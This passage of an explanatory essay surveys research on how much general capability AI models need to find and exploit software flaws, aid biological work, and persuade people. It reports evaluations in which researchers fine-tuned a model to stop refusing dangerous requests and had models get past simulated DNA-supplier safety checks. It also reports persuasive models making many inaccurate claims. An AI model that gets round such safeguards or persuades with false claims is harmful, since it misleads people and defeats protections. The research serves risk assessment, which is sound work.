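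GLM 5.1 used an average of 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with about 10 million for Anthropic's models. The extra work apparently made up for its lower capability, and each investigation cost about as much as one with Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet model. When Provos tried a much smaller model, a distilled version of Qwen 3.5 (one trained to imitate a larger model), it couldn't run the workflow at all. Searching for vulnerabilities therefore seems to require a minimum level of general capability, above which extra search can substitute for more capability. With this scaffold, the minimum lies somewhere between the small Qwen model and GLM 5.1, which is too large for an ordinary workstation. A scaffold that left fewer decisions to the model might lower the minimum further.

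Fort argues that many cheap, adequate models searching all the code will find more vulnerabilities than one brilliant model that must guess where to look. Whether this holds depends on how often the cheap models flag code that isn't vulnerable.

It is hard to tell how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities, because people also began to search harder. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations, and the total exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for that money. Other AI tools had already scanned curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

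### Flaws that cause no crash

Many flaws never make a program crash. For example, a website might let customers read each other's invoices by changing a number in the address. The program does what its developers wrote, so noticing the problem requires understanding who should be allowed to see which invoices. Detecting this kind of flaw seems more likely than other kinds of detection to require broad knowledge.

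Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on flaws of this type in four programs, where human reviewers had confirmed 144 of them. Recall is the share of the real flaws that a model found, and precision is the share of its reports that were right. A selection of the results:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 76.5% | $22.23 |
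| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.5% | 78.8% | $3.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 75.0% | $9.38 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 24.4% | 76.3% | not given |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 16.0% | 82.6% | $4.29 |
| Claude Mythos | 13.9% | 80.0% | not given |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 11.7% | 71.3% | $5.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 6.7% | 88.9% | $0.17 |

Mythos came 15th of 17 on recall, but the comparison is unfair to it. Semgrep could use Mythos only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and scored the reports by a different method. GLM 5.2's lead over Mythos is also only about three flaws.

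GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds, while the best and worst models in the table differ by a factor of 5.7. One of the scaffolds is Semgrep's product, so the company had an interest in this result. Still, it agrees with Vidoc's experience that the information a model is given, and the order it comes in, can matter more than the choice of model.

Among models run with Semgrep's standard prompt, general capability predicted performance only loosely. Opus 5 came first and the open-weight models generally did worse, but the cheaper Luna beat the more expensive Sol, and GLM 5.3 found fewer flaws than its predecessor. Without a specialised scaffold, no model found as many as 40% of the flaws.

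### Building a working exploit

The case for small models is much weaker for exploits. When Fort asked his models how one might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, they reasoned sensibly and some outlined plausible plans. But none proposed the unusual step that Anthropic's exploit relied on, and none had to build an exploit. Fort suggests that the ability to invent such steps distinguishes models like Mythos.

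Several tests compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, the older model from the same company:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Minor crashes, one run from each of about 7,000 starting points | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers in the same test | 0 | 10 |
| Working Firefox exploits, with some protections removed | 2 | 181 |
| Known flaws exploited within two hours each, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

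Given the same number of runs, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes, so it was only moderately better at finding flaws. But it wrote about ten times as many exploits in one test and ninety times as many in another. If Anthropic is right that it gave the model no special training for this, most of the difference comes from general capability, and exploiting flaws depends on general capability far more than finding them does. Anthropic ran all of these trials itself, though university researchers led the work on the test in the last row.

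That test is *ExploitGym*, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws, three-quarters of Mythos Preview's total. Its standard version switches off some of the software's defences. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) also describes ExploitBench, which leaves those defences on. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages, and divides each exploit into 16 steps that a computer can check. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only those since Opus 4.6 made progress towards an exploit. Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws.

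GPT-5.5 did so with two, and only with OpenAI's own scaffold. According to The Decoder, its best average was 5.51 of the 16 steps, compared with 9.90 for Mythos Preview. So two models that perform fairly similarly on easier exploits can differ greatly on harder ones. Bugcrowd, a security company that helped develop the benchmark, thinks publicly available models can speed up skilled researchers' work but can't replace elite exploit developers.

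Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into an index. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

Results from XBOW, a company that automates security testing, are more mixed. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) calls Mythos Preview a major advance in finding possible flaws, especially when it can read the source code. But SecurityWeek reports that XBOW found the model less impressive at confirming exploits, sometimes too literal, and prone to exaggerating the practical importance of its findings. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview at finding flaws in websites on a fixed budget. Even for an expert, then, a weaker model can be the better choice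 if it is cheap enough to run more often.

All of these results come from general models, so they may overestimate how much general capability a model needs to exploit a flaw. A computer can check automatically whether an exploit works, and known flaws provide examples to practise on. Exploit writing therefore meets most of the conditions under which specialist systems did so well at chess. The examples are much scarcer than chess games, since even ExploitGym has only 898 flaws, and each takes much more work to set up. But a developer could train a smaller model almost entirely on writing exploits, and none of the companies in this dispute tested a model trained that way. Among released models, general capability matters more for exploiting than for any other stage, but this may also be the stage where specialised training could replace most of it.

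### Attacking a whole network

An attack on an organisation usually takes many steps after the first exploit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks, where a model has to find and carry out the whole sequence alone. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on these simulations. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model. It completed the network The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

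Because every step has to succeed, small differences in reliability per step greatly change the overall success rate. A model that succeeds at each step 97.5% of the time completes all 20 steps of a task in about 60% of attempts, while one that succeeds 90% of the time does so in about 12%. Real networks also have people and software watching for intruders. After AISI's first round of tests, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on well-defended networks.

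In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Skilled people can already use different models for different stages and do the rest themselves, rather than wait for one model that can do everything. Provos, for example, used GLM 5.1 to find a flaw and then Opus 4.7, a stronger model, to work out how serious it was. A company policy that sets a single threshold for cyber capability may therefore miss a model that is poor at developing exploits but good enough to do most of the searching for flaws.

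## Biology: specialist models, general models and the people who use them

A security researcher can make up for a model's weaknesses, for example by choosing which file it examines. In biology the user matters even more. A model that only handles DNA sequences has almost no general capability, so its user must know what to ask for, judge whether the output makes sense and carry out the experiments. A chatbot has a great deal more, which can partly replace the expertise a novice lacks. The amount of general capability a system needs therefore depends on who is using it.

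### Models that read and write sequences

Biologists write DNA with four letters and proteins with about twenty, so developers can train a network on these sequences much as they train a language model on text. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). It can process a million letters at once. A user gives it the beginning of a gene and it completes the sequence, the way ChatGPT completes a text (Stanford University, 2025).

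Without further training, Evo 2 can predict which mutations are harmful, including some in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. It can also write new DNA. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes how researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and tested 285 of its designs for new ones, of which 16 worked. This 6% success rate was good enough because researchers could identify the working designs in the laboratory, although doing so is far slower than checking who won a game of chess.

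*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews similar successes with protein models. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and later models also design new proteins. ProGen produced enzymes that worked about as well as natural ones while sharing as little as 31% of their sequence. AlphaProteo designed proteins that bound to their targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier methods.

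These results are still far from a dangerous organism. Chan and colleagues point out that predicting a structure, designing a protein, writing a genome and producing a viable organism are separate achievements, and that a new sequence is not necessarily harmful. They know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. Evo 2's longer sequences also lack much of the large-scale organisation of real genomes.

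Evo 2 may be less narrow than it looks. The Arc Institute reports that it can infer a pattern from a few examples in its input, and that it did this better than Qwen3 language models of similar size. But it cannot read a question, suggest a project or explain why an experiment failed.

Such models are easy to get. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and looked closely at 57 of the most advanced. Of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. A would-be user is therefore more likely to lack expertise than access to a model.

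### What the user adds

Suppose that a project to make a new protein has three steps, and that these are the chances of completing each one:

| | Planning | Designing the sequence | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Expert | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| Sequence model | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Chatbot | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The numbers are invented. If whoever is best at each step does it, an expert with the sequence model completes the project 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8). A novice with the same model completes it less than 1% of the time. Adding the chatbot raises the novice's chances to 6.4%, almost matching an expert without AI (7.2%). After that, only better laboratory work would help the novice much.

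The expert can reach a 50% success rate with a system that has almost no general capability, while the novice cannot reach it even with both systems. An evaluator who reported a single threshold for this project would therefore be wrong about at least one of the two users.

Real users vary more than this. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from a chatbot than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. Governments may gain the least relative to what they could already do, but a small improvement could matter more because they also have the staff and laboratories to use it.

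The calculation depends on the assumptions that a chatbot cannot improve a novice's laboratory work and that the better partner does each step. The second assumption requires the novice to recognise when the chatbot is right. Researchers have now tested both assumptions.

### Better answers than virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment went wrong. Chan and colleagues report that the best model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering within their own areas of expertise. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model did better than 94% of the virologists.

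The virologists' low score has a lot to do with the format, in which a participant must pick out all the true statements from a list of 4 to 10. With five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time gets 22% of the questions right, and someone who does so 85% of the time gets 44% right. The gap between the model and the virologists may therefore be smaller than the twofold difference in their scores suggests. The virologists also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and, unlike at work, could not ask colleagues.

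Still, a general model reached expert level on this test in 2025, so expert performance on it requires no more general capability than a leading model had that year. Doing the work could require much more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the part of the test that needs no images, describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

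### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices can use such knowledge. Their 57 participants had little or no experience with complex biological experiments. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between tasks where they could use language models and tasks where they had only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did longer programming tasks, mostly one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

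Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with models also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests the experts had taken. The written results come from only ten people, who all knew when they were using AI, but the effect is too large for these limitations to explain it.

However, the models often did better alone than with a novice. The novices must have rejected some correct answers or failed to ask for them. On such questions the novice added nothing and sometimes made the result worse, so the step did not always go to whichever of the two was better at it.

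### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether language models help novices with hands-on laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher and no written instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

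The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with language models managed this (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

With so few successes, though, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The 95% range for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so access to the models could have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

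Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models did better on 21. In a statistical analysis that combined all the tasks, their estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet group's, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. But Hong and colleagues chose this analysis only after seeing how few people finished.

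The participants' records suggest why expert knowledge helped so little. Language models gave usable instructions for cell culture, but for a task that required choosing and joining pieces of DNA, they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and novices could not tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded a picture. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

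Hong and colleagues also tested the participants' nonverbal reasoning, a rare measurement of the user's own general capability. The same increase in score multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by 1.95 in the internet group and by 1.84 in the group with models. If the models had made up for weaker reasoning, the score should have mattered much less in the group that had them. There is no sign of this, but the groups are too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two effects, and the result for the group with models is not statistically significant on its own.

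The trial can't show what a determined group could do with the best available help. Participants used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the leading ones, received four hours of training in how to use them, and had no software connecting the models to laboratory equipment. In other respects the trial made the job easier than it would really be, because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Chan and colleagues mention a later analysis, according to which people overestimate how much of a barrier hands-on skill is, since newer models can give accurate guidance through comparable work. But a novice could still fail with accurate guidance, and no trial has yet tested novices in a laboratory with 2026 models.

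### General models that operate specialist software

A user may not need to supply the general capability if a chatbot can operate the specialist software itself. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models tools for writing and running code and compared them with people who had at least two years of programming experience and a doctorate in biology or equivalent experience. Together, these people spent 175 hours on the tasks. The scores below exclude cases where a model refused.

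| Task | Human experts, average | Models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments that fit together | 33% | 70% to 100% |
| Getting past DNA suppliers' safety checks (simulated) | 22% | 39% to 78% |
| Writing a program for a laboratory robot | 20% | 51% to 100% |

Four of the eight models refused all or nearly all attempts at the second task, so that range covers only the other four.

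Every model that attempted a task beat the median expert, so the benchmark can't show how much general capability expert performance requires. The threshold may be anywhere at or below the general capability of the weakest model tested. The models did worst on the safety checks, the only task without a published method to follow. This could mean that new problems require more general capability than known ones, but the human experts found the safety checks about as hard as programming the robot.

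The human scores are probably too low. Liu and colleagues turned each task into a programming problem, but biologists normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand. Several experts lost points through coding errors. The comparison shows that the models were better than these biologists at biology tasks in the form of code, a format that favours language models.

Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for three experiments, and all three produced the right DNA. A human assistant loaded the programs and passed on any error messages, and the model usually fixed the errors in one attempt. The model did better here than in simulation, apparently because it did not always test its work there without being made to. The assistant contributed no biological expertise but kept the model testing and fixing its programs,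 which a scaffold could also do.

Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, tested general models on software that includes protein-design models. This is the closest any study has come to putting a chatbot in the place of the expert who uses a specialist system. The best models wrote more complete plans than 11 human experts and interpreted the software's results better, but the experts were at least as good at running the software. The models were poor at deciding what kind of change to make, and even the best would seldom complete the whole sequence of steps without help. Some weaker models often stopped before using any tools, but did far better in runs where they continued.

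A better scaffold may lower the general capability required. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, 2026) describes a language model that operates Rosetta, a long-established program for designing proteins and similar molecules. The model matched specialised models and human experts, but only in an environment built for the purpose. With careful prompts alone, it often failed to produce valid commands. Experts had to build the environment once, after which users with much less expertise could benefit from it.

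### OpenAI's worst-case test

Most of these experiments tested models roughly as their developers released them, which reveals little about how capable further training could make them. Before releasing its open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate this directly. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not train such a model from scratch but could fine-tune it. They then did what such an attacker might do, using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained it further on biology questions while giving it access to a web browser.

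Fine-tuning greatly improved GPT-OSS-120b's results on many biology tests. It still did worse than o3, OpenAI's stronger general model, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, where it led by one point. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. The fine-tuned model remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had created training data specifically for that skill.

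Most of the improvement came from the browser and from the end of the refusals. The end of the refusals raised the score without teaching the model any biology, because the earlier score had understated what the model could do. The browser is a real specialised investment, but a small one that almost any user could make. Letting several copies of the model vote on the answer brought no improvement.

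OpenAI's dangerous level for biology, "High", means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisers concluded the same about the fine-tuned model. Wallace and colleagues tried much harder than most testers, so the model's failure to reach "High" is some evidence that doing so requires more general capability than this model has.

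Wallace and colleagues name several weaknesses in their evidence. Their datasets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not train the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had removed from its original training data. OpenAI also wanted to release the model and set the threshold for "High" itself. Since the "High" level refers to novices, the result doesn't show how useful the model would be to an expert.

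Wallace and colleagues made the same attempt in cybersecurity, with a very different result. They trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose so little that the gain could be due to chance. On simulated networks, neither the model nor o3 completed anything without hints. The browser provided helpful information in only 4% of cases, and there were no refusals to remove.

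Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising ideas too early. A lack of general capability limited its results, as the scarcer ingredient does in the toy formula, and more practice at hacking did not help. Repeated attempts helped slowly, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. The same model explained the subtle OpenBSD flaw when Fort showed it the right piece of code, so its general capability was apparently enough for that step but not for a whole attack.

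### Removing knowledge and keeping general capability

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed specialised material from training, rather than adding it as fine-tuning does. They trained several language models from scratch, all with 6.9 billion parameters and the same amount of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list connected with dangerous biology. The strictest version of this filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents.

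They then gave the models a test of biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. In a version where the model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

Two models can therefore have the same general score and differ enormously in one specialised kind of knowledge. The close correlation that Xie and colleagues found between virology and general ability may hold only because developers train their models on similar text. This experiment is close to a direct test of whether the general factor is "deep" or "contingent", and the result favours "contingent", at least for factual knowledge in biology.

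A weaker filter may have no effect. OpenAI had cut some of the biology text in GPT-OSS-120b's training data by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had the same general scores and no such cut. Perhaps a model can still learn most facts when half of the documents that mention them are removed, but not when nearly all of those documents are.

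The effect of filtering on the ceiling is harder to judge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still lacked much of the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training, while filtering withstood 10,000. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training text, and an attacker who could afford that much training could probably afford more. Obtaining suitable text might be the greater obstacle, since the researchers who built the test and its document collection reported spending over $200,000 on them.

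The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them. Combining such passages with fine-tuning defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried. So filtering lowers what the model can do as released and makes it harder to improve, but it may barely reduce what the model can ultimately do for someone who can find the right documents. An expert knows which documents those are, but a novice usually doesn't. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can find the documents may not gain much from the model anyway.

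The same seems to be true of sequence models. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 without the viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. It found that the model made worse predictions about human viruses and produced "effectively random" sequences for their harmful proteins. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of viral data it had lacked, which made it modestly capable at one prediction task.

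O'Brien and colleagues worked with small models that were weak even for their size, and tested them only with multiple-choice questions. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a few documents, but not for broad tendencies such as writing abusive text. Practical skill in biology may need both precise facts and general reasoning. A fact about a virus may appear in very few documents, but working out why an experiment failed also takes reasoning that a model can learn from text about almost anything.

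## Persuasion: does changing minds need a general mind?

A model can persuade people through writing alone, whereas its help with biology depends on a person to carry out the laboratory work. The user's skill therefore matters much less in persuasion, which makes it easier to see which capabilities the model itself needs.

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", as Lee (2023) reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. On this view, a system can be much better at persuasion than at other tasks.

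*What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that talking is not a narrow task. It responds to a proposal to build an AI only to persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI. If one world leader's views changed completely after talking to the AI, the others would be on their guard. To succeed anyway, the AI would have to predict how people might react to each thing it could say, and steer them towards an unlikely outcome. The page argues that an AI could only do this if it could think the thoughts people think, and that its developer couldn't restrict this ability to predicting people, just as training a system to drive red cars wouldn't keep it from driving blue ones.

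Altman's prediction and the page's claim could both be right, because a system can be broad without being superhuman at most things. They may also be about different kinds of persuasion. Altman's prediction could come true if AI persuaded people better than skilled humans do, which is the weaker kind and the only one experiments have tested. The page is about convincing almost anyone of almost anything.

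### Short messages

For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write messages of about 200 words on ten US political issues. The models ranged from one with 70 million parameters to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the leading models. The 22 open-weight models received the same brief training in following instructions. The 25,982 American participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, most of them after reading one message by a model or a person.

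A message from a model of average size raised agreement by 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points, which Hackenburg and colleagues call sharply diminishing returns. But general capability also tends to grow with the logarithm of model size, so we would expect roughly this pattern if persuasiveness kept pace with general capability.

Individual models are better evidence of a threshold. Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus. The overall trend implies a gap of nearly five points between them, even if Claude 3 Opus had only 300 billion parameters. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones.

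The team also checked whether each message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Models that averaged two or fewer of these three were not persuasive, while the leading models had perfect scores. After the team adjusted for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. The larger models may have done better mainly because the smallest ones were often incoherent or off topic. The team hadn't planned this analysis, and the score rises with size, so the two effects are hard to separate. Still, a model about as capable as Qwen1.5-7B seems able to write a short political message as persuasive as a person's.

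### What makes a model more persuasive

Holding a conversation requires more of a model than writing a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, with one model, were 41% more persuasive than a single message. With another model, they were 52% more persuasive.

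The table compares the gains from different changes. Its last column shows how much more training computation would produce the same gain, at the study's average of 1.59 points per tenfold increase.

| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation | 1.59 | 10 times |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 | 160 times |
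| Reward model, open-weight models | 2.32 | 29 times |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 2.5 times |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28 times |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 1.9 times |

The conversions are very rough. The figure for GPT-4o could be anywhere between 44 and about 1,900 times, given the uncertainty about the effect of scale alone.

A reward model rates another model's output. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system used the one with the highest rating. With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, moved opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was trained with about 50 times as much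 computation. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems.

However, the reward model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. A small model wrote the replies, but a large general model chose among them, so the whole system had much more general capability than Llama. The experiment would be far better evidence of a low threshold if a small model had also chosen the replies.

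The gain from the newer GPT-4o is also weak evidence that specialised training matters more than scale. The two versions were about the same size and differed in their later training. But OpenAI presumably didn't do that training to win political arguments, and it may have improved the model at many other tasks. The training that Hackenburg and colleagues designed for persuasion added much less than this to commercial models. Fine-tuning open-weight models on the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

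Scale also made models more persuasive. Among open-weight models with identical later training, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 points. Basic fluency may be the threshold for being persuasive at all, but these data suggest that general capability beyond it still helps.

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. Supplying facts on 707 issues takes broad knowledge, though a system that argued about only one issue might need much less. The claims were often wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

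### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of people as persuaders. Participants discussed British policy in writing for about 14 minutes without knowing whether their partner was human.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, points | AI's lead, points |
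|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Their coaching included practice against the AI and a tool that showed how the AI would have replied at any point in their past conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results.

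In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average by 7 pence.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. Held to roughly human length and speed, the AI made 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The models therefore argued about as well as champions within the same limits, and became superhuman by writing more. Writing faster requires no extra general capability, so any system that argues at expert level should become superhuman at this task once it can work at its own speed.

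For short written conversations, Altman's prediction has held up. But the models tested were all general, so the results can't show that a narrow system would do as well. The closest to a specialist system was a debating system described in 2021, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that it couldn't match professional debaters. Llama 3.1 8B without the reward model moved opinions by about 6 points in the 2025 study, which would place it between random members of the public and the tournament's best performers. The two studies used different issues, so this comparison only roughly indicates where expert level begins.

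### Persuading without understanding the person

If persuasion requires a detailed understanding of people, a model that can't work out what someone thinks should persuade badly. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. The target knows only some of the proposals' effects. It switches to the persuader's preferred proposal if it learns the right two facts, but chooses a different one if it learns everything. In the hard version, the persuader must first ask what the target knows and values.

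The first target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully and ignored rhetoric. When persuaders couldn't see what the target knew and valued, OpenAI's o3 won 6% of games, no better than chance, while people won 29%. In these games, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. When persuaders could see what the target knew and valued, o3 won 65% and people won 22%.

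When human participants played the target instead, o3 won 51% of the hard games, against 34% for human persuaders. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and the team had to exclude more than half of all games, mostly because the target had misunderstood their assigned values. But o3 clearly did far better with people than with the program, either because people volunteered what it needed to know or because it persuaded them with rhetoric.

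Personalisation also added little in the 2025 study, even when the model knew a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. Argyle et al. (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not much more persuasive than one generic message. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, they also found little benefit from conversation.

Ordinary persuasion seems to require little understanding of the individual. The argument about wary politicians is harder to dismiss, because none of these participants had a strong reason to resist. The program, a little like a wary politician, could not be charmed, and o3 failed to persuade it. o3 dates from April 2025, so newer models may do better.

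### Is this the dangerous task?

A change of opinion in a survey is not harmful in itself, and what people do may depend on things other than their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

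Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with the effect on signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. An evaluator who ranked models by their effect on opinions might therefore pick the wrong ones as most dangerous. But with only 15 combinations, the 95% range for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

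The effects also faded. In September 2026, researchers contacted participants in the debate and canvassing experiments again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on donations any more.

The main obstacle to influencing a whole population may be getting people to take part. Few voters will discuss pensions with a stranger's chatbot for 14 minutes unless someone pays them, and a more capable model may not change that. Fraud is different because, as in hacking, each attempt takes little effort and a few successes are enough. A small model may therefore be capable enough to make fraud dangerous.

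AI may also influence people without anyone intending it. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman said that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so existing models have enough general capability for this kind of influence.

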